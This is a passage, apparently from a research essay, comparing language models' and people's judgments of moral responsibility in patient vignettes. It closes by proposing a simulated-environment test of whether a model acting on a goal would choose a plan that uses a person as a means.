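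The models also rated Patient B as much less responsible if he had no access to information about the risk, while people's ratings barely changed. This is surprising, since an agent's beliefs usually have a strong influence on how people judge him. Perhaps the participants thought that anybody who drinks heavily or takes drugs knows it is unhealthy, even if he has never heard about the danger to his kidneys. If so, the disagreement may have been about what Patient B knew, not about whether ignorance is an excuse.

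Even when the model chose a patient, it was only answering a question about a story. It didn't have to notice a moral problem in the middle of another task, find out the facts or carry out a plan. To learn whether a model distinguishes means from side effects when it acts, researchers would have to give it a goal in a simulated environment, with a quick plan that uses someone as a means and a slower plan that doesn't. They could then see which plan it carried out, and whether it still chose the quick one when the goal was already secure.
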